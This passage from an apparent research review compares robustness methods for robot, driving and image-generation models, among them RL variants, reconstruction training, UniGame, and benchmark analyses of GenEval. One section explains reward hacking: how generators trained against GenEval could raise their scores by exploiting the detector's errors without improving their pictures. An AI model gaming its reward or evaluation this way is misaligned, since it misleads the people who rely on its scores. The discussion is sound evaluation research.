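Liu and colleagues suspect that neither SFT nor RL makes a model robust to visual changes beyond those in its training scenes. A reward for completing the task doesn't indicate which changes in the image the robot should ignore. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add this information to PPO. For each image $o$, they make one version, $o_{\mathrm{same}}$, with a different background and no distracting objects, and another, $o_{\mathrm{moved}}$, with the target object in a new position. With $\ell$ as the instruction, the loss is

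$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,\ell)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_{\mathrm{same}},\ell)\big) - \lambda_2 \min\!\big(c,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,\ell)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_{\mathrm{moved}},\ell))\big)$$

The first added term penalises the model for changing its movements when only the background has changed. The second rewards it for changing them when the target has moved, up to a limit $c$. Together, the two terms raised average success under unfamiliar visual conditions by 9.1 points over plain PPO for OpenVLA and by 16.6 for $\pi_{0.5}$, another VLA. The model also improved under new lighting, which the added terms had not covered. RL can improve visual robustness, but here it needed a training signal beyond task success. The experiments took place in a simulator, which made the altered images easy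 to produce.

### Driving with degraded cameras

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, compared driving models before and after RL. Their main test, NAVSIM, contains 12,146 recorded scenes. In each, the model plans the next four seconds and receives a score out of 100:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = 100\; N D\; \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

$N$ stands for avoiding collisions, $D$ for staying on the drivable area, $P$ for progress, $T$ for keeping a safe time margin to other vehicles, and $C$ for comfort. Because $N$ and $D$ multiply the rest, a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero. NAVSIM scores one plan per scene, and other vehicles don't react to it. Mistakes can't accumulate, so the test can't show an execution benefit like the one RL brought to Liu and colleagues' robot.

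The table gives scores on clean images and average scores under five corruptions: blur, darkening, motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and noise. The last row shows a version of ReCogDrive-2B that Fu and colleagues trained on blurred and darkened images during imitation learning.

| Model | Clean, imitation only | Clean, after RL | Corrupted, imitation only | Corrupted, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
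| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.4 | 90.7 | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 | 90.5 | 84.9 | 88.6 |
| NoRD | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| ReCogDrive-2B, augmented | 86.8 | 91.1 | 86.2 | 90.1 |

Most or all of RL's gain survived corruption in every case, but RL did not consistently make the models less sensitive to corruption. After RL, Qwen-Drive lost fewer points to corruption, NoRD lost more, and the ordinary ReCogDrive-2B lost almost as many as before. In ReCogDrive, RL trains only the planner and leaves the VLM frozen, so it can't improve the visual features.

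The gain disappeared for two of the models under NAVSIM's second version, which adds measures that the RL reward did not include, such as consistency between successive plans. On clean images, RL lowered ReCogDrive-2B's score under this version from 86.4 to 81.3 and Qwen-Drive's from 85.8 to 82.0, while NoRD's rose from 76.3 to 84.5. ReCogDrive-2B's consistency score fell from 86.2 to 27.5.

To measure how much the models rely on vision, Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey and recorded how many points each model lost. RL increased this loss in all seven pairs of models, by 1.4 points for Qwen-Drive, 2.1 to 8.0 for the ReCogDrive family and 17.7 for NoRD. But a model with a higher clean score can lose more points. Qwen-Drive's clean score rose by 2.6 points, more than its loss did, so its score on grey images also rose.

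The evidence is clearer for NoRD. RL increased its loss on grey images by much more than it raised its clean score. Before RL, NoRD lost only 18.6 points without a usable picture, whereas two other models lost between 43 and 50. Its small losses under corruption were therefore partly because it made little use of the camera. RL had the opposite effect in the *ProSR* experiment, where GRPO taught a VLM to answer spatial questions without the picture. A driving reward is probably harder to get by guessing, because a safe plan depends on the particular road.

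### Showing corrupted images during RL

Standard GRPO used only clean images. Fu and colleagues tried three variants that also used blurred and darkened images. Scene-GRPO uses one image condition per scene, which is clean half of the time, for all eight plans in the group. Pair-GRPO generates half of the plans from the clean image and half from a corrupted one.

RA-GRPO adds distillation to Pair-GRPO. It takes the best plan that the model made from the clean image, $x^*$, and trains the model to make the same plan from the corrupted image $c_k$. In simplified form, the extra loss is

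$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = -0.1\,\log \pi_\theta(x^* \mid c_k)$$

It applies only if $x^*$ earned a positive reward and beat the average plan from the corrupted image. The table compares each variant, in points, with standard GRPO. The last two columns show how much less the model lost to corruption. Each run starts from a separately trained imitation model.

| Variant | Clean score | Blur and darkening (used in training) | Motion blur, JPEG and noise (not used) |
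|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-GRPO, one run | −0.12 | +1.61 | +0.94 |
| Pair-GRPO, one run | −0.22 | +1.67 | +0.93 |
| RA-GRPO, one run | −0.48 | +2.41 | +0.91 |
| Scene-GRPO, average of two runs | −0.14 | +1.11 | +0.67 |
| RA-GRPO, average of two runs | −0.51 | +2.23 | +0.85 |

Training on corrupted images during RL made the model more robust, even to corruptions it hadn't seen in training, and Scene-GRPO showed no significant loss on clean images. Over two runs, the benefit was about a third smaller than in the first run alone. In the one-run comparison, distillation improved robustness further only for the corruptions used in training. It also lowered the score on clean images by about half a point, which matters because the five best earlier methods are within 0.83 points of one another.

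These results come from models that had seen only clean images during imitation. Adding blurred and darkened images at that stage worked better, cutting the drop in score under those corruptions from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering the score on clean images. Standard GRPO then increased the drop to 0.84. With RA-GRPO instead, the drop was 0.19. On a separate development set, using corrupted images the way Scene-GRPO does led to a drop of 1.52 points, compared with 0.61 for standard GRPO.

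Fu and colleagues conclude that robustness is best learned before RL. Their final model, DriveBase+, is trained in this order with a larger VLM and scores 91.3 on clean images and 90.8 on corrupted ones. They also trained its VLM further on either clean or augmented images before RL. Compared with keeping the VLM frozen, training it on clean images increased the drop in score under severe blur and darkness by 0.33 points, while training it on augmented images reduced the drop by 0.66.

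### Is augmentation enough?

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) test robot models more broadly in *LIBERO-Plus*, using 10,030 altered versions of tasks from the LIBERO simulator, covering seven kinds of alteration. When they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose for the arm.

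RL did not solve the starting-pose problem there either. RIPT-VLA, which uses RL, succeeded in 31.2% of these tasks, compared with 31.9% for the standard OpenVLA-OFT. Both already succeeded in about 97% of the unaltered tasks, so RL may have had few failures to learn from.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether augmentation alone explains gains under visual change. Its method, DILL, first trains two encoders. One learns to give similar vectors to the same robot movement under different visual conditions, and the other learns to capture the conditions. The VLA then learns to predict the first encoder's vector for the next moments, while a penalty discourages it from retaining information about the visual conditions. A control model had the same augmented data but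 learned only to imitate. Both models then trained on unaltered LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with OpenVLA-OFT restricted to the same external camera as the other models.

| Alteration | Control with augmentation | DILL | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.6 | 95.3 |
| Camera position | 39.3 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Lighting | 56.8 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Background | 50.5 | 70.0 | 93.6 |
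| Image noise | 6.3 | 68.7 | 49.9 |
| Average of these four alterations | 38.2 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | | 21.4 | 38.7 |
| Reworded instruction | | 2.9 | 70.5 |
| Object layout | | 55.1 | 69.9 |
| Total for all seven | | 50.8 | 55.8 |

Augmentation alone does not explain DILL's robustness. The control, trained on augmented data, did as well as DILL on unaltered tasks but scored 31 points lower on average under visual changes. It almost always failed on noisy images, although its training data included noise. Fei and colleagues had more success with augmentation, perhaps because their altered scenes came from the test tasks and were used in the last stage of training. Kim and colleagues' control could have lost its robustness during its final training on unaltered scenes.

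In another experiment, augmentation raised the ID score without teaching the model what to ignore. Kim and colleagues trained models on five tasks seen only from the left and five seen only from the right. Augmentation raised success on the training combinations from 68% to 82%, but lowered it from 22% to 10% for a camera placed midway. With the views swapped, the augmented model succeeded in only 2% of attempts, and in 69% it performed a task associated with the view instead of the one requested. DILL succeeded in 58% and performed the wrong task in this way in 5%. In a similar swap on a real robot arm, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2%.

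### What a single OOD score hides

DILL has the best average of the three models under visual changes, but its total is lower than OpenVLA-OFT's, mainly because it nearly always fails when the instruction is reworded. Newer models have higher totals but remain uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% with a new starting pose, though changes of viewpoint remain difficult. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model succeeds in 96.8% of the original tasks and 80.0% of the altered ones.

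Even a score for one kind of change can mislead. OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues removed the instructions, its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Like NoRD with its camera, the model appeared robust to changes in an input it hardly used. Tests can expose this by changing the input so that the correct action also changes, but not by only rephrasing or blurring the input.

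## What carries over when models are trained to reconstruct images or to earn image rewards?

Generated images are harder to score than robot tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, which either succeed or fail. Many different images can fit one prompt, and researchers usually have another model score them. A gain in image generation therefore has to hold up when the scoring model changes as well as when the prompts change.

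### Reconstruction Alignment

Reconstruction Alignment (RecA) trains a unified model to redraw a picture from the vectors that its own understanding encoder produces. The prompt contains these vectors instead of a caption, plus one of 360 variants of "Describe the image in detail." Xie and colleagues designed RecA because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. For example, captions rarely mention the colour of broccoli, which in their view is why models draw it green even when asked for yellow.

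The general form of the loss also has room for two ordinary objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{text}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{image}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the loss for answering questions about pictures, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}$ is the loss for drawing pictures from captions. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}$ to 1 and $\lambda_{\mathrm{image}}$ to 0, so RecA includes no training on drawing from captions. They set $\lambda_{\mathrm{text}}$ to 1 for Show-o and Harmon, which use the same weights for understanding and generation and might otherwise get worse at answering questions. They set it to 0 for OpenUni and BAGEL, where the understanding part of the model stays frozen. Show-o's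 CLIP encoder is also frozen. Harmon uses one encoder for both tasks, so nothing in it is frozen.

RecA works best when the encoder passes on the meaning of a picture but little fine detail. BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 78.8 to 82.4 after training to rebuild pictures from 224-pixel versions, but only to 79.2 with 512-pixel versions. With codes from its VAE, which preserve the most detail, the score was 78.5. One version of Show-o has an understanding encoder that produces the same kind of tokens the model generates, so when it was given full-size pictures, it copied the tokens from its prompt. The loss fell almost to zero, but the GenEval score also fell, from 68.7 to 66.6. Giving the model blurred pictures instead raised the score to 72.2.

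### How far RecA's gains extend

The table shows scores before and after RecA. T2I-CompBench has 2,670 prompts that test shape, texture, depth and other properties, and the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores the images.

| Model | GenEval | DPGBench | T2I-CompBench | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 66.2 → 72.3 | 82.21 → 84.94 | 82.12 → 84.47 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| OpenUni-3.6B | 61.9 → 74.1 | 79.02 → 82.75 | 78.84 → 86.49 | 0.43 → 0.54 |
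| Harmon-1.5B | 72.9 → 85.7 | 80.93 → 87.21 | 81.36 → 88.03 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 → 82.4 | 84.03 → 85.29 | 86.74 → 87.89 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

All four models improved on the first three benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Xie and colleagues suggest that BAGEL gained little because its earlier training in image editing had already taught it to reconstruct images. A fifth model, BLIP-3o, could also reconstruct images well before RecA, which made its reconstructions worse. RecA therefore seems to help mainly models that cannot already reconstruct images well.

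Most of Harmon's improvement on GenEval came from placing objects correctly (from 44.9 to 75.7) and giving each object the right colour (from 51.1 to 76.6). Counting improved by only 2.7 points in Harmon and 0.4 in OpenUni, which Xie and colleagues attribute to image encoders capturing number poorly. But on T2I-CompBench's prompts about number, the same two models gained 10.6 and 11.5 points. Either the two sets of prompts test different things or one benchmark's judge is wrong, so it is unclear whether RecA improves counting.

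The choice of training images hardly affected Harmon's results. Its GenEval score was between 85.2 and 85.7 after training on ordinary photographs or on any of three sets of synthetic images, and it was 84.6 with 10,000 images instead of 240,000. This suggests that RecA mostly helps the model use its existing knowledge to generate images, since new knowledge would depend more on the training images. The choice mattered more for BAGEL. Images from the generator Midjourney degraded its output, and Xie and colleagues switched to images from FLUX, another generator, which had also supplied some of BAGEL's original training data.

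Harmon scored only 74.8 on GenEval after SFT on captioned Midjourney images, and denser captions did not help. SFT followed by RecA scored 89.0, compared with 85.9 for the reverse order. Both runs used BLIP3o-60k, in which 7,000 captions nearly duplicate GenEval's prompt templates. RecA alone is largely protected from such leakage, probably because it doesn't use the captions.

RecA also improves editing, which its training does not include. BAGEL's score on the editing benchmark ImgEdit rose from 3.38 to 3.75, higher than the score of a version fine-tuned on 300,000 editing examples. RecA had little effect on understanding. Harmon's accuracy on POPE, the test for hallucinated objects, went from 83.8% to 83.9%, and its scores on four other benchmarks changed little.

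These results show that RecA helps with prompts it was not trained on, but not that it makes models robust to distribution shift. GenEval fills in templates such as "a photo of a {object1} and a {object2}" with the names of common objects. A robustness test would alter each prompt, for example by adding typing errors or translating it into another language, and measure whether the trained model's performance drops less than the starting model's. T2I-CompBench comes a little closer because it includes oddities such as a pentagonal stop sign. Unfamiliar content can also defeat reconstruction. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a unified model given a picture of a pink banana drew a pink shoe. More direct evidence comes from an independent re-test of RecA, which the next section discusses alongside rival methods such as UniGame.

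### Reconstruction as an aid to understanding

Reconstruction can also help a model that only answers questions. In an ordinary VLM, the language model produces an output vector for every image token, but training ignores these vectors and corrects only the text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced a method called ROSS that uses them to rebuild the image. The loss is

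$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert J(z_t;\, x_{\mathrm{image}},\, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big]$$

A frozen VAE first compresses the image into a code. Adding random noise $\epsilon$ to the code gives $z_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise. A small network $J$ learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$ and the language model's output vectors for the image, $x_{\mathrm{image}}$. It can do this well only if those vectors still describe the image in detail. $J$ is needed only in training, which takes about 10% longer than usual.

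ROSS worked best with VAE codes, which preserve fine detail, as the reconstruction target, whereas RecA did worst with them as input. These findings are compatible because a model has to retain information to reconstruct a detailed target but can copy from a detailed input.

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without reconstruction on four combinations of image encoder and language model. The largest gains, from 8.0 to 12.7 points, were on MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP-style encoders tend to miss. Gains on two hallucination tests were smaller, at 0.9 to 3.3 points on HallusionBench and 0.2 to 0.9 on POPE. In a comparison where 102,000 examples carried the extra image loss, reconstruction raised the MMVP score from 32.0 to 37.3, while training the model to generate new pictures from captions lowered it to 30.0.

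ROSS also made better use of depth maps, which are images that show how far away each point is. On SpatialBench, adding a depth map raised its average score from 57.7 to 66.1, while the ordinary model's fell from 55.0 to 53.6. Both models had trained on examples with depth maps, so this shows that ROSS learned more from them but doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of input.

The main experiments on ROSS did not include corrupted images or altered questions. Oh and colleagues tested both when they compared ROSS with their own method, Vittle, which takes the opposite approach and discards detail. They retrained ROSS on the data used for LLaVA-1.5 so that only the training method differed.

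| Test | Standard tuning | ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, unaltered | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| POPE, altered images | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| LB-COCO, unaltered | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| LB-COCO, altered images | 73.4 | 72.0 |
| LB-COCO, altered questions | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| LB-COCO, both altered | 62.3 | 60.0 |

The small gain on POPE persisted under corruption, but ROSS scored lower than standard tuning on every version of the open-ended questions in LB-COCO. ROSS started from a lower score and was no more sensitive to the alterations. When both picture and question changed, it lost 14.4 points, compared with 15.5 for standard tuning. LIT, another method that encourages a model to retain more visual information, almost matched standard tuning on unaltered questions, at 77.5, but scored only 58.9 when both were altered. LB-COCO has only 90 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain, but retaining more visual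 information evidently doesn't guarantee better answers under shift.

*Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains understanding and generation together with a method called UAE. A model writes a caption for a picture, and an image generator redraws the picture from the caption alone. The reward is higher when the redrawn picture is closer to the original, and a version of GRPO uses this reward to train both the captioning model and the generator. Unlike RecA, UAE passes information about the picture to the generator only as text, so a higher reward requires a more informative caption.

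UAE improved image generation and helped with locating objects and recognising small ones, with a trade-off on text-heavy images. The gains in understanding are a form of transfer, because the reward is for reconstruction and not for answering questions. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes UAE as rewarding correct answers and human preference, but the UAE paper describes a reconstruction reward. Tests of locating objects and recognising small ones do not measure robustness to corrupted or misleading images.

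A later method, *ReasonUni* (2026), uses a single network to write descriptions and generate images, and reports gains in both understanding and generation. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), however, found that training on both tasks together improved understanding but harmed generation in a model that shared all its weights. In a model with separate weights for images and text, it did the reverse. The two abilities helped each other when the tasks required the same knowledge.

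### Training image generators with rewards

GRPO can train an image generator much as it trains a model that answers questions. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The difference is in how the generator produces a picture.

Janus-Pro generates pictures token by token, like text, so GRPO applies directly. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had the model write a plan of what the picture should contain before generating it. Several reward models score the finished picture, and a single update trains the model on both the plan and the image tokens. The trained model outperformed Janus-Pro by 13% on T2I-CompBench and 19% on WISE.

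A plan is especially useful on WISE, where the model has to work out what the prompt refers to. If a prompt asks for Einstein's favourite instrument, the model can write "violin" before it starts to draw. RecA adds no such step, which may be why it did little for two of the four models on WISE. But the comparison with Janus-Pro doesn't separate the effect of writing a plan from the effect of the rewards, and more detailed text can help a great deal without any training. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the share of pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev that people judged correct rose from 73.1% to 95.3% when it received expanded versions of GenEval's prompts.

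Many other generators use flow matching, which *LaDi-RL* (2026) sets out as follows. Training mixes a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $x_1$ and teaches a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\big]$$

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps. Nothing after the starting noise is random, which is a problem for GRPO because it has to compute each step's probability in order to raise or lower it. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding a little noise at every step. Adding less noise made training much less efficient.

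The rest works much as it does for text. The generator makes $G$ pictures for a prompt, each in $T$ steps, and $\hat A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of picture $i$. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) writes it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

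The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the picture. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in one update, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. Every step of a picture receives the same advantage, so a step that placed an object correctly gets the same credit as one that blurred its edges.

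### Whether GenEval still matches human judgement

The main evidence for many of these gains is GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts in six categories, such as counting and position. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, checks for the requested objects, and CLIP identifies their colours. The positions of the detector's boxes determine whether one object is above, below or beside another. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *GenEval*, reported that the automatic verdict matched human judgement on 83% of pictures from the generators of that time.

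Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, collecting 23,226 human judgements. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and a picture counted as correct if at least two said it did. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for the original prompts and for more detailed versions.

| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, detailed prompts | People, detailed prompts |
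|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval scores were within about three points of human judgement for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval also ranked BAGEL above Gemini, while people preferred Gemini by more than five points. With detailed prompts, the four newest generators all scored at least 94.8% in human evaluation, so the benchmark has little room left to measure progress.

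GenEval can misjudge a model's improvement even when the model is compared only with its own earlier version. Detailed prompts improved FLUX.1-dev by 16.7 points on GenEval and 22.2 points in human evaluation. For Qwen-Image, the gains were 5.8 and 2.4 points. If post-training changes the look of a model's pictures as much as detailed prompts do, GenEval could overstate or understate the gain by several points. Harmon's 12.8-point gain from RecA is probably too large to be explained by such errors, and T2I-CompBench, which uses a different judge, also supports it. BAGEL's 3.6-point gain is less certain.

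Later work supports the finding that GenEval rejects many good pictures. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to guide generators without retraining them, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 of its pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. EPIC had scored below two rival methods on GenEval, so its developers had reason to look for such errors. They didn't check for mistakes among the pictures marked correct. *DynEval* (2026) also identifies GenEval's dependence on an object detector as a weakness.

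Kamath and colleagues built a harder replacement, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts each combine between three and ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and relations. A typical one asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question about each element and records the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the right answer. For a prompt with $N$ elements, there are two scores:

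$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The first score measures how many elements are right, and the second is a stricter measure of the whole image. If three elements have probability 0.95 and the fourth has 0.05, the first score is 0.73 and the second is 0.46.

People judged that the best generator got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, so generators still have ample room to improve on GenEval 2. Soft-TIFA's stricter score ranks the generators in nearly the same order as people do, but it is too high. It was 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people judged only 31.0% of that model's pictures fully correct.

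VLM judges are also subject to the drift that affected GenEval. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen VLMs with VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt. Each VLM agreed well with people about image generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. Asking about each element of the prompt separately reduced this decline.

### When the judge's errors become the target

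Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. In the driving experiments, RL raised two models' scores on the measure it rewarded but lowered their scores on a broader one. With image generators, the reward can keep rising while the pictures get worse.

GenEval's known errors show how this could happen if it served as the reward. Its position rule allows two boxes to overlap only slightly. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail, because the suitcase's box lies largely inside the table's. GRPO would then favour pictures in which the suitcase is not really under the table. The detector is also tuned to dining tables as they appear in COCO, usually seen from above with chairs or people around them. It missed the table in a good picture by BAGEL, so using its output as a reward would favour that conventional view.

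In the human study, people accepted 92.4% of Qwen-Image's pictures but GenEval accepted only 81.4%, so GenEval rejected at least 11% of the pictures even though they were correct. A generator in that position could raise its score by up to 11 points without getting more pictures right, just by making its correct pictures easier for the detector to recognize.

The KL penalty limits this kind of drift, and using several reward models, as *T2I-R1* does, makes the errors of any one of them harder to exploit. Neither removes errors that all the reward models share. GenEval also doesn't measure visual quality, so it would not detect a decline in it. *DynEval* therefore scores both visual quality and whether the picture matches the prompt.

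Another check is whether generators add visual styles that the prompt did not request. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains image generators with feedback from a critic model, tests for this by having a separate VLM answer four yes-or-no questions about every test picture. It also measured the standard error of the scores, which was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein with one picture per prompt. Averaging four pictures per prompt reduced it to 0.6 and 1.2, so even then a difference of one or two points between two versions of a generator may be due to chance.

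## How do these methods compare when unified models are tested side by side?

RecA and reward-based training aim mostly to improve image generation, and their developers tested them mostly on image-generation prompts. Those tests leave open whether post-training can make a unified model's answers more robust. Su, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *UniGame*, using two sets of questions that are easy for people but hard for models. Three of them later worked on *TorchUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which re-tests UniGame, RecA, SFT and other methods using the same evaluation procedure.

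### How UniGame works

UniGame trains a unified model on difficult pictures that the model generates itself. It adds one small network, called the perturber, which has 2.1 million parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The frozen image encoder turns a training picture into visual tokens $z$, and the perturber adds a small change $\delta$ to them.
2. The model's own image generator $G$ turns the changed tokens into a new picture.
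3. The model answers the original question about the new picture, and an update to the perturber makes the error larger.
4. At intervals, the pictures that caused the largest errors go into a buffer of up to 50, provided that CLIP finds that they still match the text of the question.
5. The language model trains on original pictures and pictures from the buffer, always with the original answers. Only its LoRA weights change.

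In slightly simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_U}\,\max_{\theta_C}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\mathrm{Enc}(G(z+\delta))\big) - \mu\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_{\max}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the image encoder, and $\theta_U$ and $\theta_C$ are the trainable weights of the language model and the perturber. The perturber's updates raise the whole expression, and the language model's updates lower it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for the original picture and 0.3 for the redrawn one, the two losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so the redrawn picture has exposed a weakness. The penalty on $\delta$ and the limit $\varepsilon_{\max}$ keep the perturber from raising the loss just by ruining the picture.

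Su and colleagues also argue theoretically that the perturber raises a lower bound on the worst possible loss. This offers limited assurance, because training against a lower bound removes the weaknesses that the perturber finds but may leave worse ones in place.

The main experiments use Janus-Pro-7B, which has one shared transformer but separate image encoders for understanding and generation, according to *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026). The perturber's position therefore matters. Su and colleagues place it after the language model in their text but apply it to the encoder's output in their pseudocode, so anyone reproducing the method would have to determine which is correct.

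### Why the changed tokens become pictures

Earlier methods of this kind trained a model directly on altered versions of its internal vectors. These vectors may not correspond to any possible picture, so a model can learn to handle them without getting better at handling inputs it will encounter. To test whether decoding the vectors into pictures helps, Su and colleagues trained UniGame with and without this step, keeping the limit on $\delta$ and the number of training steps the same. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 in per cent, where plain SFT scored 79.5.

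| Training on adversarial changes | Tokens used directly | Tokens decoded into pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No check on the result | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| Check on similarity of vectors | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| Check on similarity of vectors, plus buffer | 80.2 | |
| Check with CLIP | | 82.7 |
| Check with CLIP, plus buffer (full UniGame) | | 83.4 |

Decoding added 2.6 points in each of the two rows that allow a direct comparison. The checks and the buffer each added less. Without decoding, adversarial changes performed worse than plain SFT until a check was added.

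UniGame trains on VQAv2's own training questions, so the ablation shows that decoding helps in distribution, but not that it improves robustness. When the tokens stayed undecoded, random noise did slightly worse than adversarial changes (78.5 against 78.9). The ablation didn't test decoded random changes, though, so part of the benefit of decoding could come from training on more varied pictures.

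The method is also sensitive to its settings. Giving the perturber four layers instead of three lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 81.2%, which removed more than half of the gain over SFT. The perturber needed a learning rate 250 times that of the language model, because the language model otherwise dominated training.

### NaturalBench and AdVQA

*NaturalBench* (2024) introduced the first of the two tests. Its developers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs in which CLIP or a similar model matched one picture with the other's caption. ChatGPT wrote questions whose answers differ between the two pictures, and people removed faulty questions.

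Each group in the benchmark has two pictures and two questions, so a model gives four answers per group. Each question has a different correct answer for each picture. A model that ignores the pictures therefore gets exactly half of the answers right and never gets a whole group right. A model that guesses each answer by an independent coin flip gets a whole group right with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$.

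Models often fail by giving the same default answer, such as "yes", for both pictures. GPT-4o answered 65.0% of the questions correctly for both pictures. Using its answer probabilities but forcing it to give a different answer for each picture raised this to 94.0%. The same constraint would raise the score of random guessing from 25% to 50%, but GPT-4o evidently detects many differences between pictures that its ordinary answers don't reflect.

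Su and colleagues use NaturalBench as their OOD test and describe its photographs as taken in difficult conditions, such as poor light or from unusual viewpoints, but its developers didn't choose them for those conditions. The photographs in its English part come from two ordinary captioned collections, Flickr30K and DOCCI, and the test is hard because it pairs similar photographs. A gain on NaturalBench is therefore better evidence that a model attends to details than that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of picture.

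The way NaturalBench was built also exposes a weakness in UniGame's CLIP filter. UniGame keeps the original answer when it redraws a picture, even if the correct answer has changed. If three sheep become two, the model still trains on "three" unless CLIP catches the change. But NaturalBench's developers easily found about 2,000 pairs of pictures that CLIP and BLIP-2 confuse.

The second test, AdVQA, comes from *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Paid workers looked at a photograph and tried to find a valid question that the model that won the 2020 VQA challenge would answer wrongly. This took about five tries and four minutes on average. Other people confirmed that the model was wrong and that the question needed the picture, and ten more supplied answers. The resulting 28,522 examples include questions about the brand of a television and the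 number of cartoon drawings on a cat's tie.

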